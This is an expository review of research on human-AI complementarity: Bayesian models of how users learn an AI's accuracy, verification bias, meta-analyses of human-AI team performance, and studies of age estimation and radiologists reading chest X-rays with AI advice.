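The users in this model know exactly how accurate they and the AI are, but real users have to learn this. A standard way to model such learning is the Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown success rate with two counts. A user with the belief Beta(2, 2) starts as though they had seen the AI give two right answers and two wrong ones. They expect it to be right 50% of the time but are very unsure. If the AI then gets 8 of 10 cases right, the user adds 8 to the first count and 2 to the second, which gives Beta(10, 4), with a mean of 10/14, or 71%. The mean is below the observed 80% because the user started out expecting 50% and has seen only ten cases.

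How the user should act on this belief depends on how accurate they think they are. When the user and the AI disagree in a yes-or-no task with independent errors, the user should side with whichever is more likely to be right. After the same ten cases, a user who thinks they are 60% accurate should therefore follow the AI, while one who thinks they are 80% accurate should keep their own answer.

Suppose the AI is right 71% of the time, as both users believe. If the user who claims to be right 80% of the time is actually right only 60% of the time, they reject the AI's advice whenever they disagree with it and score 60% when they could have scored 71%. A user who is right 80% of the time but believes they are right only 60% of the time always follows the AI and scores 71% instead of 80%. More experience with the AI would not help either user, and neither would publishing its accuracy, because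 they are wrong about their own accuracy.

Learning can also be slow. If an AI is right 85% of the time and a user knows they are right 80% of the time, a user who starts with a Beta(2, 2) prior on the AI's accuracy needs to see more than 24 cases at the 85% rate before their estimate of its accuracy exceeds 80%. That would take up most of a typical experiment, even if participants were told which answers were correct.

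A user who knows only their own and the AI's overall accuracy will side with the same party in every disagreement, which is not enough for complementarity. They also need to learn where the AI is accurate. Suppose the AI gets 9 of 10 routine cases right but only 4 of 10 unusual ones. A user who starts with a separate Beta(2, 2) belief for each kind of case will estimate the AI's accuracy at 79% on routine cases and 43% on unusual ones. If the user is right 60% of the time on both kinds, they should follow the AI only on routine cases. If these success rates continue and both kinds are equally common, the user will score 75%, compared with 65% for the AI alone and 60% for the user alone. A user who wrongly thinks they are 80% accurate will reject the AI's advice on both kinds and stay at 60%.

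The categories have to match the AI's real strengths, and people may choose the wrong ones. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports experiments with standardised maths questions in which people judged AI as they would judge a person. They took failure on an easy question as strong evidence that the AI would fail harder ones, and success on a hard question as a sign that it would answer easier ones correctly. The AI's performance did not correlate with how difficult the questions were for people. A simple Beta model gives every observed case the same weight, so it would miss this kind of error.

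*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader Bayesian account. In this framework, a user has several possible pictures of how an AI works, each with a probability. The user's trust that the AI will meet a given standard depends on how likely it is to do so under each picture, weighted by these probabilities. For example, a user might think an AI is equally likely to be careful, succeeding 90% of the time, or careless, succeeding 50% of the time. They would expect success 70% of the time, and 76% after seeing one success. An explanation of how the AI works could also change the probabilities.

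On this account, trust is appropriate if the user's estimate of the AI's chance of success equals the actual chance. Zahedi and colleagues object to models that reduce trust to reliability, because people also care about an AI's methods and goals. In their experiments, changing what people believed about an agent changed their answers to a questionnaire on trust. But appropriate trust in this sense isn't enough to decide whether to follow the AI, since the overconfident user above would have it too.

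### When decisions hide the outcomes

The models so far assume that the user always finds out whether the AI was right, but in many jobs the user doesn't. A doctor who orders a biopsy, the removal of tissue for testing, finds out whether the patient had cancer, but may never know if they send the patient home instead. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically how such missing outcomes can prevent a user from learning whether a machine is better than they are.

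De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who sees a long series of cases. For each case, the person judges whether action is needed, and the machine produces a separate assessment. The person does not know whether the machine is the better type, whose advice should prevail when the two disagree, or the worse type, whose advice should not. The person acts if the probability that action is needed is high enough, and updates their belief about the machine only after acting, which De Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

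In an illustrative example, a doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. The machine is either a better type, which correctly diagnoses 90% of each group, or a worse type, which correctly diagnoses 70%. The doctor orders a biopsy when a patient seems more likely than average to have the disease. With these numbers, the doctor follows the machine whenever they think it is more likely to be the better type, and otherwise follows their own judgement.

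Every correct prediction that the doctor observes multiplies the odds in favour of the better type by 90/70, and every observed error divides them by three. The doctor's belief therefore rises only if they see more than about 4.4 correct predictions for each error. Suppose the machine really is the better type and 20% of patients are ill. In 1,000 patients, the doctor would see:

| | When following the machine | When following their own judgement |
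|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 260 | 320 |
| Correct predictions by the machine | 180 | 288 |
| Errors by the machine | 80 | 32 |
| Correct predictions per error | 2.25 | 9 |
| Doctor's belief in the machine | Falls | Rises |

A doctor who follows the machine performs biopsies only on patients it flags. They see its 80 false alarms but not the 720 healthy patients it correctly cleared, so they lose confidence in it and eventually go back to their own judgement. They then perform biopsies on some of the patients the machine cleared, find that it was right about most of them, and regain confidence. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and in the long run the doctor follows the machine about 47% of the time and is right about 85% of the time, which is better than the doctor's 80% alone but worse than the machine's 90%.

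De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this permanent hesitation occurs when the machine is better and cases that need action are rare enough. In the example, the doctor eventually learns that the machine is better only if more than about 33% of patients need action.

A machine that is worse than the doctor creates a different danger. The doctor will recognise that it is worse if cases needing action are rare enough, but may settle permanently on the wrong belief if they are common. In the example, this becomes possible when more than about 65% of patients are ill. At 70%, a doctor who follows the machine sees 490 correct alarms and only 90 false ones in 1,000 patients, so their confidence in it grows. A doctor who follows their own judgement sees the machine make 434 correct predictions and 186 errors, so their confidence in it shrinks. Because of a few early cases, two equally able doctors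 using the same machine could therefore end up with opposite and permanent habits, and someone who met them later might well attribute the difference to personality.

The same problem can prevent people from achieving complementarity that is available. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a machine whose output is best combined with the person's own judgement. The person should act only when both agree if the machine raises alarms too readily, but should act on an alarm from either if it raises them sparingly. The person doesn't know which kind of machine they have, so they don't know which rule to follow.

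Consider a sparing machine that flags 70% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, used by the same doctor on patients of whom 10% are ill. The doctor considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If we count each unnecessary biopsy as one point and each missed case as nine, the cost for 1,000 patients is:

- 360 for the doctor alone
- 315 for the machine alone
- 270 if the doctor acts on an alarm from either
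- 405 if the doctor acts only when both agree

Under de Véricourt and Gurkan's conditions, this doctor is certain to end up with the worst of the four policies. Once the doctor suspects that the machine flags patients too readily, they act only on patients it flagged. Each of these patients counts as further evidence that the machine flags people readily, whatever the biopsy shows. The doctor's ability and the machine's are both compatible with complementarity, but experience leads the doctor away from it.

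Researchers often attribute people's overriding of a good algorithm to an inherent mistrust of machines, called algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an announcement from the authors' business school, stresses that the doctor in their model can override a good algorithm without such mistrust. Mistrust can still make the outcome worse. When 20% of patients are ill and the doctor has the better machine, a doctor who gives each of its errors more than about twice the proper weight will stop hesitating and dismiss it permanently.

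These failures require both hidden outcomes and a person who neglects what the hidden cases imply. The doctor learns nothing from patients who receive no biopsy, but those patients do provide evidence. In the example with 20% of patients ill, the better machine clears 740 patients in 1,000, and the worse one would clear 620. A doctor who noticed how often the machine cleared patients could infer which type they had without seeing any more outcomes. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their appendix that a decision-maker who makes full use of unverified cases learns the truth. In this example, giving those cases about a third of their proper weight is enough. An institution could also reveal the missing outcomes, for instance by following up a random sample of patients who had no biopsy.

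A more far-sighted doctor can reduce the problem by occasionally following the machine just to learn about it, but even an ideal learner may stop too soon. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies someone who repeatedly chooses whether to take a risk of unknown size, and who balances the benefits of learning against its downsides as well as possible. If the bad outcome is unlikely, this person either experiments forever and learns its true probability, or stops and overestimates it. By the same reasoning, a user could sensibly give up on an AI after some early failures and never discover that such failures were rare.

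### What these models assume and predict

Each model makes the user ideal in most respects and flawed in one. Amin and colleagues' user misjudges only the overlap. De Véricourt and Gurkan's user knows their own accuracy and the exact accuracy of both possible machines, and neglects only the unverified cases. These simplifications let us trace an effect to a cause, but they also make the numerical thresholds unlikely to hold for real users, who may count evidence twice, overrate themselves and see only some outcomes, all at the same time.

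The models also keep the user's ability fixed, although reliance may change it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn a task partly by checking an assistant's answers. An assistant that is always right gives them little reason to check, so it may teach them less than one known to make mistakes, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. The theory predicts that perceived reliability affects what people retain only by changing how much they check. If so, a very accurate AI could gradually weaken the independent judgement that complementarity depends on.

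Choices alone rarely show which explanation is right. A user who keeps rejecting a good AI may have begun with strong doubts, may overrate themselves, or may have seen a misleading sample of outcomes. A Bayesian model with a freely chosen prior can fit any of these stories. Researchers therefore need to ask people for their estimates of the AI's accuracy and their own, and to control which outcomes they see. Several predictions are then open to experiment:

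- If advice repeats evidence that a user already has, the user will become too confident, and telling them where the advice came from will reduce the effect.
- When overlap is high, a weak AI will make users worse, and a stronger AI with the same overlap may make them better.
- Correcting a user's estimate of their own accuracy will change how often they follow the AI, even if they learn nothing new about it.
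- Revealing what happened in cases where the user did not act will reduce permanent hesitation about a better AI, with the largest benefit when cases needing action are rare.
- If a worse AI advises on a task where action is usually needed, equally able users will split into lasting groups of followers and rejecters. Changing the order of the first few cases at random will change which group a user joins.

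## Experiments that report averages for whole systems

Most experiments on people working with AI report one average for participants who worked alone and another for those who had AI help. These averages can show whether a group achieved complementarity with a given system, but not which of its members did. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 such experiments.

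The review covers peer-reviewed papers in English published between January 2020 and June 2023, found by searching three databases. An experiment qualified only if it reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met these criteria. They contained 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or measures. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The systems date from before mid-2023, and few used generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

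### What the averages show

Some studies count correct diagnoses and others give marks out of seven, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around their average. The full formula also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. In the earlier example, a person scores 60% alone and 70% with an AI that scores 75% on its own. If these are group averages and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is +1.0 for augmentation and −0.5 for complementarity. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

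| Studies | Comparisons | Complementarity (g) | 95% interval | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 | +0.52 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 | +0.40 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | +0.74 |

AI clearly helped people on average, but the teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because less precise studies tended to find larger gains over unassisted people, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues report this pattern in the longer version of the paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), but they found no such pattern for complementarity.

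A referee raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that either the person or the AI is clearly better on average at most tasks, so combining them will rarely improve average performance. The referee also said that people are kept involved in bail decisions or radiology to catch rare, serious errors, which barely affect the average. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added a recommendation that researchers weight errors by severity. Their results therefore concern average performance and don't show whether people catch such errors.

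The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed only the studies in which the AI was better, assisted people did 0.73 better than people alone but 0.53 worse than the AI alone, so assistance closed 58% of the gap. A user who could not tell good AI answers from bad ones could do the same by accepting the AI's answer in a random 58% of cases.

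When the person was better than the AI, any improvement on the person's own score counted as complementarity. The table's two figures for this group differ slightly because they come from models fitted to all the studies. In a separate analysis of the group, both were 0.39. The improvement in this group is better evidence of discernment, because people who followed a weaker AI indiscriminately would have lowered their scores.

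The difference between decision and creation tasks is harder to interpret. In decision tasks, people choose among options or give a number, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a piece of writing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks contain routine parts that an AI can take over. But on creation tasks the teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52, which implies that the person was usually stronger than the AI. On decision tasks the AI was usually stronger. The apparent benefit of creation tasks may therefore arise because the AI systems tested on them were weak.

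### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative accuracy with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person classified 30 items in one of three tasks, either alone or with an AI's prediction in view. The researchers told those with AI help that it was 90% accurate. It was right on only 73% of the items shown, because a third of them came from groups on which it did badly. Two of the tasks had opposite results:

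| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

The interface, the AI's accuracy and the source of participants were the same in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

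Arithmetic could also explain much of the difference. Someone who recognises 10% of the reviews and guesses the rest will score 55%. If they override the AI only on the reviews they recognise, they will score 10% + 90% × 73%, or about 76%. Even if they know exactly which reviews they recognise, they add less than three points to the AI's 73%. Someone who scores 81% on birds must know at least 62% of the answers, even if each question has only two options. If they override the AI only when they know the answer, they will score 62% + 38% × 73%, or about 90%, which is what the assisted participants scored.

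This calculation assumes that people either know an answer or guess, and that the AI is equally accurate on both kinds of item. It also doesn't fully explain the hotel result. Participants scored less than the 73% they could have reached by always following the AI, so they must have rejected more correct advice than incorrect advice.

Both the task and people's ability differ in this comparison, so it cannot show which of them matters. Cabrera and colleagues also assigned different people to each task, with 25 in each condition. To separate the two, researchers would need to give the same photographs and AI to experienced birdwatchers and to beginners.

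### How far the averages support the system view

These findings support the view that complementarity is a property of the system. Task type and the relative accuracy of the human and the AI predicted whether complementarity occurred, and a designer can determine both before releasing a system. The type of participant did not predict it. Complementarity was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, and the difference between crowdworkers (−0.29) and other participants (−0.14) was not statistically significant. If this holds generally, a hospital could predict whether a system will produce complementarity from the task and from how accurate its doctors and the AI are when working alone, without studying each doctor individually.

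But the predictions would be poor. I², the percentage of variation in results that sampling error cannot explain, was 97.7%. When Vaccaro and colleagues split the studies by who was better alone, it was 98% where the AI was better and 93% where the person was. Their estimate of the variance implies that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive even though the average is negative. Among the studies where the AI was better, about 32% are positive. These estimates are rough because a few extreme results can inflate the variance, but they suggest that the outcome remains quite uncertain even when we know which party is better alone.

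Relative accuracy also depends on the user as well as the system. In the earlier example, the same AI was better than the trainee and worse than the specialist, so it would belong in the bottom row of the results table for trainees and the row above it for specialists. Dividing people into experts and non-experts does not capture this, because it classifies them by background rather than by how they compare with the particular AI. Doctors and crowdworkers also tend to take part in different experiments with different tasks, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence of what would happen if both used the same system.

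Finally, comparing studies does not show how people within a study differ. Complementarity was greater in studies whose participants were more able relative to the AI. Yet in the earlier calculation with a 75% AI and a fixed reliance pattern, the 60% user achieved complementarity and the 85% user did worse than alone. Both can be true, because more able groups may differ from weaker ones in their tasks and in how they rely on the AI. Hedges' g divides the average gain by the spread of participants' scores, so differences between participants count as noise. A g of zero could mean that nobody gained, or that half the participants gained and half lost.

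Averages can also hide the effects of design. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall difference between systems that explained their advice and those that did not. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, complementarity was −0.31 where participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, and +0.30 where they saw explanations and learned the right answers. The second figure rests on only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. Still, the overall average combines these opposite effects, so it may be wrong to conclude from it that explanations don't matter.

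### Later results with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a new meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agents found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, almost none of which had appeared in the earlier analysis. Augmentation averaged 0.53, and complementarity averaged −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

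The figure for complementarity rests on only 171 comparisons, fewer than one in ten of the newer results, because the rest came from experiments that did not measure the AI alone. In the earlier meta-analysis, complementarity rose from −0.56 among papers published in 2020 to +0.11 among those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues described as a possible sign of progress. The newer average does not continue that rise, although the tasks and AI systems are different.

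The new results also weaken the claim that participant type doesn't matter. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, although this finding concerns augmentation rather than complementarity. Complementarity was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as exploratory because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

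Only three experiments in the earlier meta-analysis had divided the work in advance, and they show that how the work is divided matters. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries averaged 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

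### When confidence does not find the right cases

A designer could also divide the work with a rule that sends each question to whichever party seems more likely to get it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about scientific knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. More than 420 non-experts answered the same questions online, with three to five people per question.

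On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human participants 49.9%. Xu and colleagues calibrated the AI's and the people's confidence scores on a separate set of questions before combining their answers. The two best rules used the human answer only when the AI's confidence was low and the people's was high, either in absolute terms or compared with the AI's. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

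Room for improvement was limited because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the 952 questions, or about 85. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 15.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers could still have reached about 78% accuracy, but the actual gain was about four questions.

The rules failed partly because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the questions about deception, its confidence in a correct answer exceeded its confidence in an incorrect one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The AI was also much more accurate overall, so it was usually the better choice even when it was unsure. The rules used its answer for 93–99% of questions.

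Better estimates of the AI's confidence might not have solved the problem. Xu and colleagues ran a further test on 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI's accuracy on these was 37.7%, far below its overall score, so its confidence was somewhat informative. But the people's accuracy was even lower, at 28.4%. The rule depended on finding questions that were hard only for the AI, and low confidence had identified questions that were hard for people too.

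On these questions, Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of overreliance. That is debatable, because giving up correct answers to follow the AI would have lowered people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong, and on average their accuracy there did not fall. The result does show that the assistance did little to help people correct the AI's mistakes.

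In another version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and passed on those it was unsure about. This helped with looking up facts and reading long texts but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving deceptively, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI was being deceptive. The same model and the same kind of participants got very different results on different tasks, which supports the system view.

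The experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, so it cannot distinguish such a gain from none. Its participants were also far from expert in many of the subjects. They scored 44% on a set of difficult science questions, while the AI scored 68%, and working scientists might have contributed much more. Newer models are stronger than GPT-5-mini, so people could have fewer errors to correct.

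### Overriding an AI well

People came much closer to the theoretical limit in an experiment by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They used Steyvers and colleagues' task of sorting distorted photographs of everyday things such as dogs and chairs, but this time the 132 participants saw the AI's answers and made the final decisions. Each person had help from an AI on 192 photographs and worked alone on the other 64. The researchers trained one version of the AI to be less accurate than people, one to be about as accurate and one to be more accurate, and assigned 44 participants to each. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each category as a shade of green. After every photograph, participants saw the correct answer.

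All three versions of the AI improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than people working alone. Participants who used that version were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, so they must have been choosing when to follow it. With the other two versions, assisted participants' accuracy was closer to that of the AI alone, which makes complementarity less clear. In all three groups, assisted participants were almost as accurate as they would have been if they had always known whether to believe their own answer or the AI's.

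Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they are unsure. They had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think harder about it. The feedback also let them learn when the AI was reliable. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study rated their confidence too, so confidence ratings alone are evidently not enough. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did not vary any of the three factors, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Immediate feedback is also rare in practice, and mislabelling a photograph of an everyday object has no serious consequences.

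A designer can add feedback and confidence ratings for every user, but expertise comes with the user. Nearly everyone had the expertise this task needed, because most adults can recognise a dog in a blurred image. The group average is therefore probably a fair guide to what another adult would achieve with the same system. It would be a less reliable guide for medical scans, where expertise varies much more.

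## Experiments that measure each user's ability and calibration

To find out which users gain from a system, researchers have to give many people the same AI, task and interface, and also test each person without the AI. Each person has to make many judgements, because a score on ten questions depends heavily on luck. In *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues chose a task that takes seconds and needs no training. Participants judged from a photograph whether a person was over 21. *Management Science* published the study in 2026.

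The researchers recruited 732 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant saw 160 faces and used a slider to report the probability that the person was over 21. Half the faces belonged to people aged 16 to 19 and half to people aged 23 to 26. Participants could earn a bonus for reporting honest probabilities, and they got no feedback during the task.

A control group of 239 people judged all 160 faces alone. The other 493 participants judged 80 faces alone and saw an AI's estimate for the other 80. The researchers used the faces that everyone judged alone to measure each person's ability and calibration, and used the rest to measure the effect of the AI. They told assisted participants that the AI was well calibrated and more accurate than the average person, but less accurate than the best. It was in fact more accurate than about 94% of participants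 working alone.

A probability above 50% counted as the answer "over 21", and ability was the percentage of these answers that were right. Confidence was the probability that a person gave to their own answer, so a report of 20% meant 80% confidence in "under 21". Calibration compared the two:

calibration = −|average confidence − percentage of answers right|

Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 70% of the time has a calibration of −20, where zero is the best possible value. About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points.

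### Who gained most

The control group scored 65.5% on the second set of faces, and people with the AI scored 6.9 points more. To find out how the gain varied between people, Caplin and colleagues fitted this equation, in which A is ability and C is calibration, both in standard deviations from the average:

accuracy = 66.0 + 4.0 × A + 0.2 × C + T × (6.2 − 2.2 × A + 1.4 × C)

T is 1 for people with the AI and 0 for the control group, so the part in brackets is the gain from the AI. Someone of average ability and calibration gained 6.2 points. Each additional standard deviation of ability reduced the gain by 2.2 points, and each additional standard deviation of calibration raised it by 1.4. The table applies the equation to people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

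| Ability | Calibration | Alone | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 62.2% | 71.9% | +9.7 |
| Low | Low | 61.8% | 68.8% | +7.0 |
| High | High | 70.1% | 75.5% | +5.4 |
| High | Low | 69.8% | 72.4% | +2.6 |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from using the AI, while those who were good at it but misjudged themselves gained the least. Calibration made almost no difference to people working alone, which makes sense, because knowing how often you are wrong doesn't help much when there is no help available.

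The average gain is 6.2 points in the equation, compared with 6.9 in the simple comparison of groups, because the assisted group also did slightly better on the faces that everyone judged alone. The coefficients imply that this difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. It may be due to chance, or assisted participants may have learned something from the AI, since they judged most of those faces after seeing some of its estimates. If they did learn from it, the measure of "ability without AI" partly reflects the AI's influence.

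### Large gains, but little complementarity

None of the four kinds of user in the table beats the AI. The AI was right about 76% of the time, a figure calculated from the number of judgements that Caplin and colleagues report in their online appendix for faces it got right and wrong. Assisted participants averaged about 72%. Assistance closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between unaided people and the AI, but complementarity was about minus four points. Caplin and colleagues report that 68% of assisted participants did worse than if they had copied the AI's recommendations.

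The other 32% matched or beat the AI, but a few of them were probably good enough to do so without help, and others were lucky. On average, assisted participants' final answers differed from the AI's on about 17 of the 80 faces, and about 7 of those answers were correct. If everyone had been exactly this good at overriding the AI, roughly a quarter would still have matched or beaten it by chance.

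The appendix also shows where people gained and lost:

| | Faces the AI got right | Faces the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70.0% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy with AI | 83.5% | 35.7% |
| Change | +13.6 | −17.4 |

With the AI's help, people corrected about 45% of the mistakes they would otherwise have made on faces that the AI got right (f in the earlier formula). They also lost about 33% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given on faces that it got wrong (o in the formula). Participants therefore had some discernment, but not enough to beat the AI alone. Their correct overrides added 8.5 points to the AI's score, and their wrong ones subtracted 12.5. Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or their own first impression would have scored about 89%.

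### Overconfident and underconfident users

Overconfident and underconfident users are likely to misjudge different faces. Suppose a user thinks someone is over 21, but the AI estimates a 75% chance that the person is under 21, or odds of 3 to 1 against the user's answer. If the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the user should divide their odds that the person is over 21 by three.

- An overconfident user is right 65% of the time on faces like this, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1, so they should switch to the AI's answer. But they feel 90% sure, or 9 to 1. After dividing by three they still favour their own answer by 3 to 1, and they keep it.
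- An underconfident user is right 80% of the time, or 4 to 1, so they should narrowly keep their answer. But they feel only 60% sure, or 1.5 to 1. After dividing by three they favour the AI by 2 to 1, and they switch.

Overconfidence should therefore do the most harm when the AI is right, and underconfidence when the AI is wrong. The results fit both predictions, but only the first is well supported. On faces that the AI got right, the gain from the AI was 2.5 points smaller for each standard deviation by which confidence exceeded accuracy. On faces that it got wrong, more confident people did 1.9 points better, but the standard error was 1.3, so the true difference could easily be zero. The AI got fewer faces wrong than right, and there were too few underconfident participants to study separately.

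This pattern suggests that well-calibrated people may have gained more mainly because they deferred more to an AI that was better than nearly all of them, not because they were better at spotting its mistakes. Most participants were overconfident, so if two people had equal ability, the better calibrated one was usually the less confident one. Less confident people follow the AI more often, which helps on the 76% of faces where the AI is right and hurts on the 24% where it is wrong. Using the estimates above, the net benefit is about 1.5 points, close to the reported 1.4-point benefit of calibration.

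Caplin and colleagues argue that calibration matters however good the AI is, because underconfident people will defer too much to a poor one. That is plausible, but their experiment used only one AI, which was good. A weaker AI would test the claim better. If calibration still predicted larger gains when most users should often overrule the AI, deference alone could not explain the link.

### What perfect calibration might do to inequality

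The AI also narrowed the differences between people. Caplin and colleagues measured this with the interquartile range, the gap between someone who does better than three-quarters of the group and someone who does better than only a quarter. They calculated it from the scores that their regression predicts:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual calibration | 5.84 | 3.86 |
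| Perfect calibration for everyone | 5.80 | 2.30 |

The AI reduced the range by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if participants had been perfectly calibrated. Less able participants also tended to be worse calibrated, so many of the people with the most to gain from the AI did not use it well.

The bottom row is a simulation, which assumes that improving participants' calibration would have the effect the regression suggests. Caplin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in under an hour, and propose combining such training with AI assistance.

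A smaller range also isn't evidence of complementarity, because it would fall to zero if everyone simply copied the AI.

### Radiologists who did not gain on average

Guessing ages is an everyday task, and participants had little at stake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied professionals at their own work. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and report the probability of various findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The AI was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays. It received only the image, whereas radiologists sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, including symptoms and laboratory results.

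Agarwal and colleagues used three designs:

- In design 1, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, half with the AI and half without. No radiologist saw the same patient twice.
- In design 2, 33 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays under all four combinations of AI and clinical history, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- In design 3, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then read them again with it.

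Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. The main analysis covered two broad categories of finding. Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. This made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have reached 88%, so combining them could have improved modestly on the AI alone.

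On average, the AI's advice brought the radiologists' probabilities no closer to the specialists' verdict, although it reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18%. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Distrust is unlikely to explain why the advice didn't help, because the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

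The AI's average effect on radiologists' performance was roughly zero because its benefits and harms offset each other. It helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the performance of those who were already confident that the patient was healthy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

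log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal decision-maker would give both a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.26, advice that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by only about two. But giving advice too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the right answer.

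The harm came from correlation neglect, which in Amin and colleagues' model means treating shared evidence as separate. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 25%. Alone, the AI's 25% looks like evidence that the finding is present, because it is well above 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as a separate clue will raise their estimate. But if the AI's figure is also based on the shadow, it suggests that the shadow is less worrying than the radiologist thought, and the radiologist should lower their estimate.

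When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists did tend to raise their estimates, whereas ideal use of the evidence would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings in designs 2 and 3 by how misleading the AI's evidence would be to someone who ignored the overlap. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1:

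| AI's evidence if the overlap is ignored | Share of readings | Effect of AI on error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI helped a lot in a quarter of readings and did a little harm in the rest, and the benefit and harm almost exactly cancelled out. These categories depend on a statistical estimate of what an ideal reader would conclude from each X-ray, so the boundaries between them are uncertain. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which doesn't fit the rival explanation that they only ever revise upwards because they fear missing a disease.

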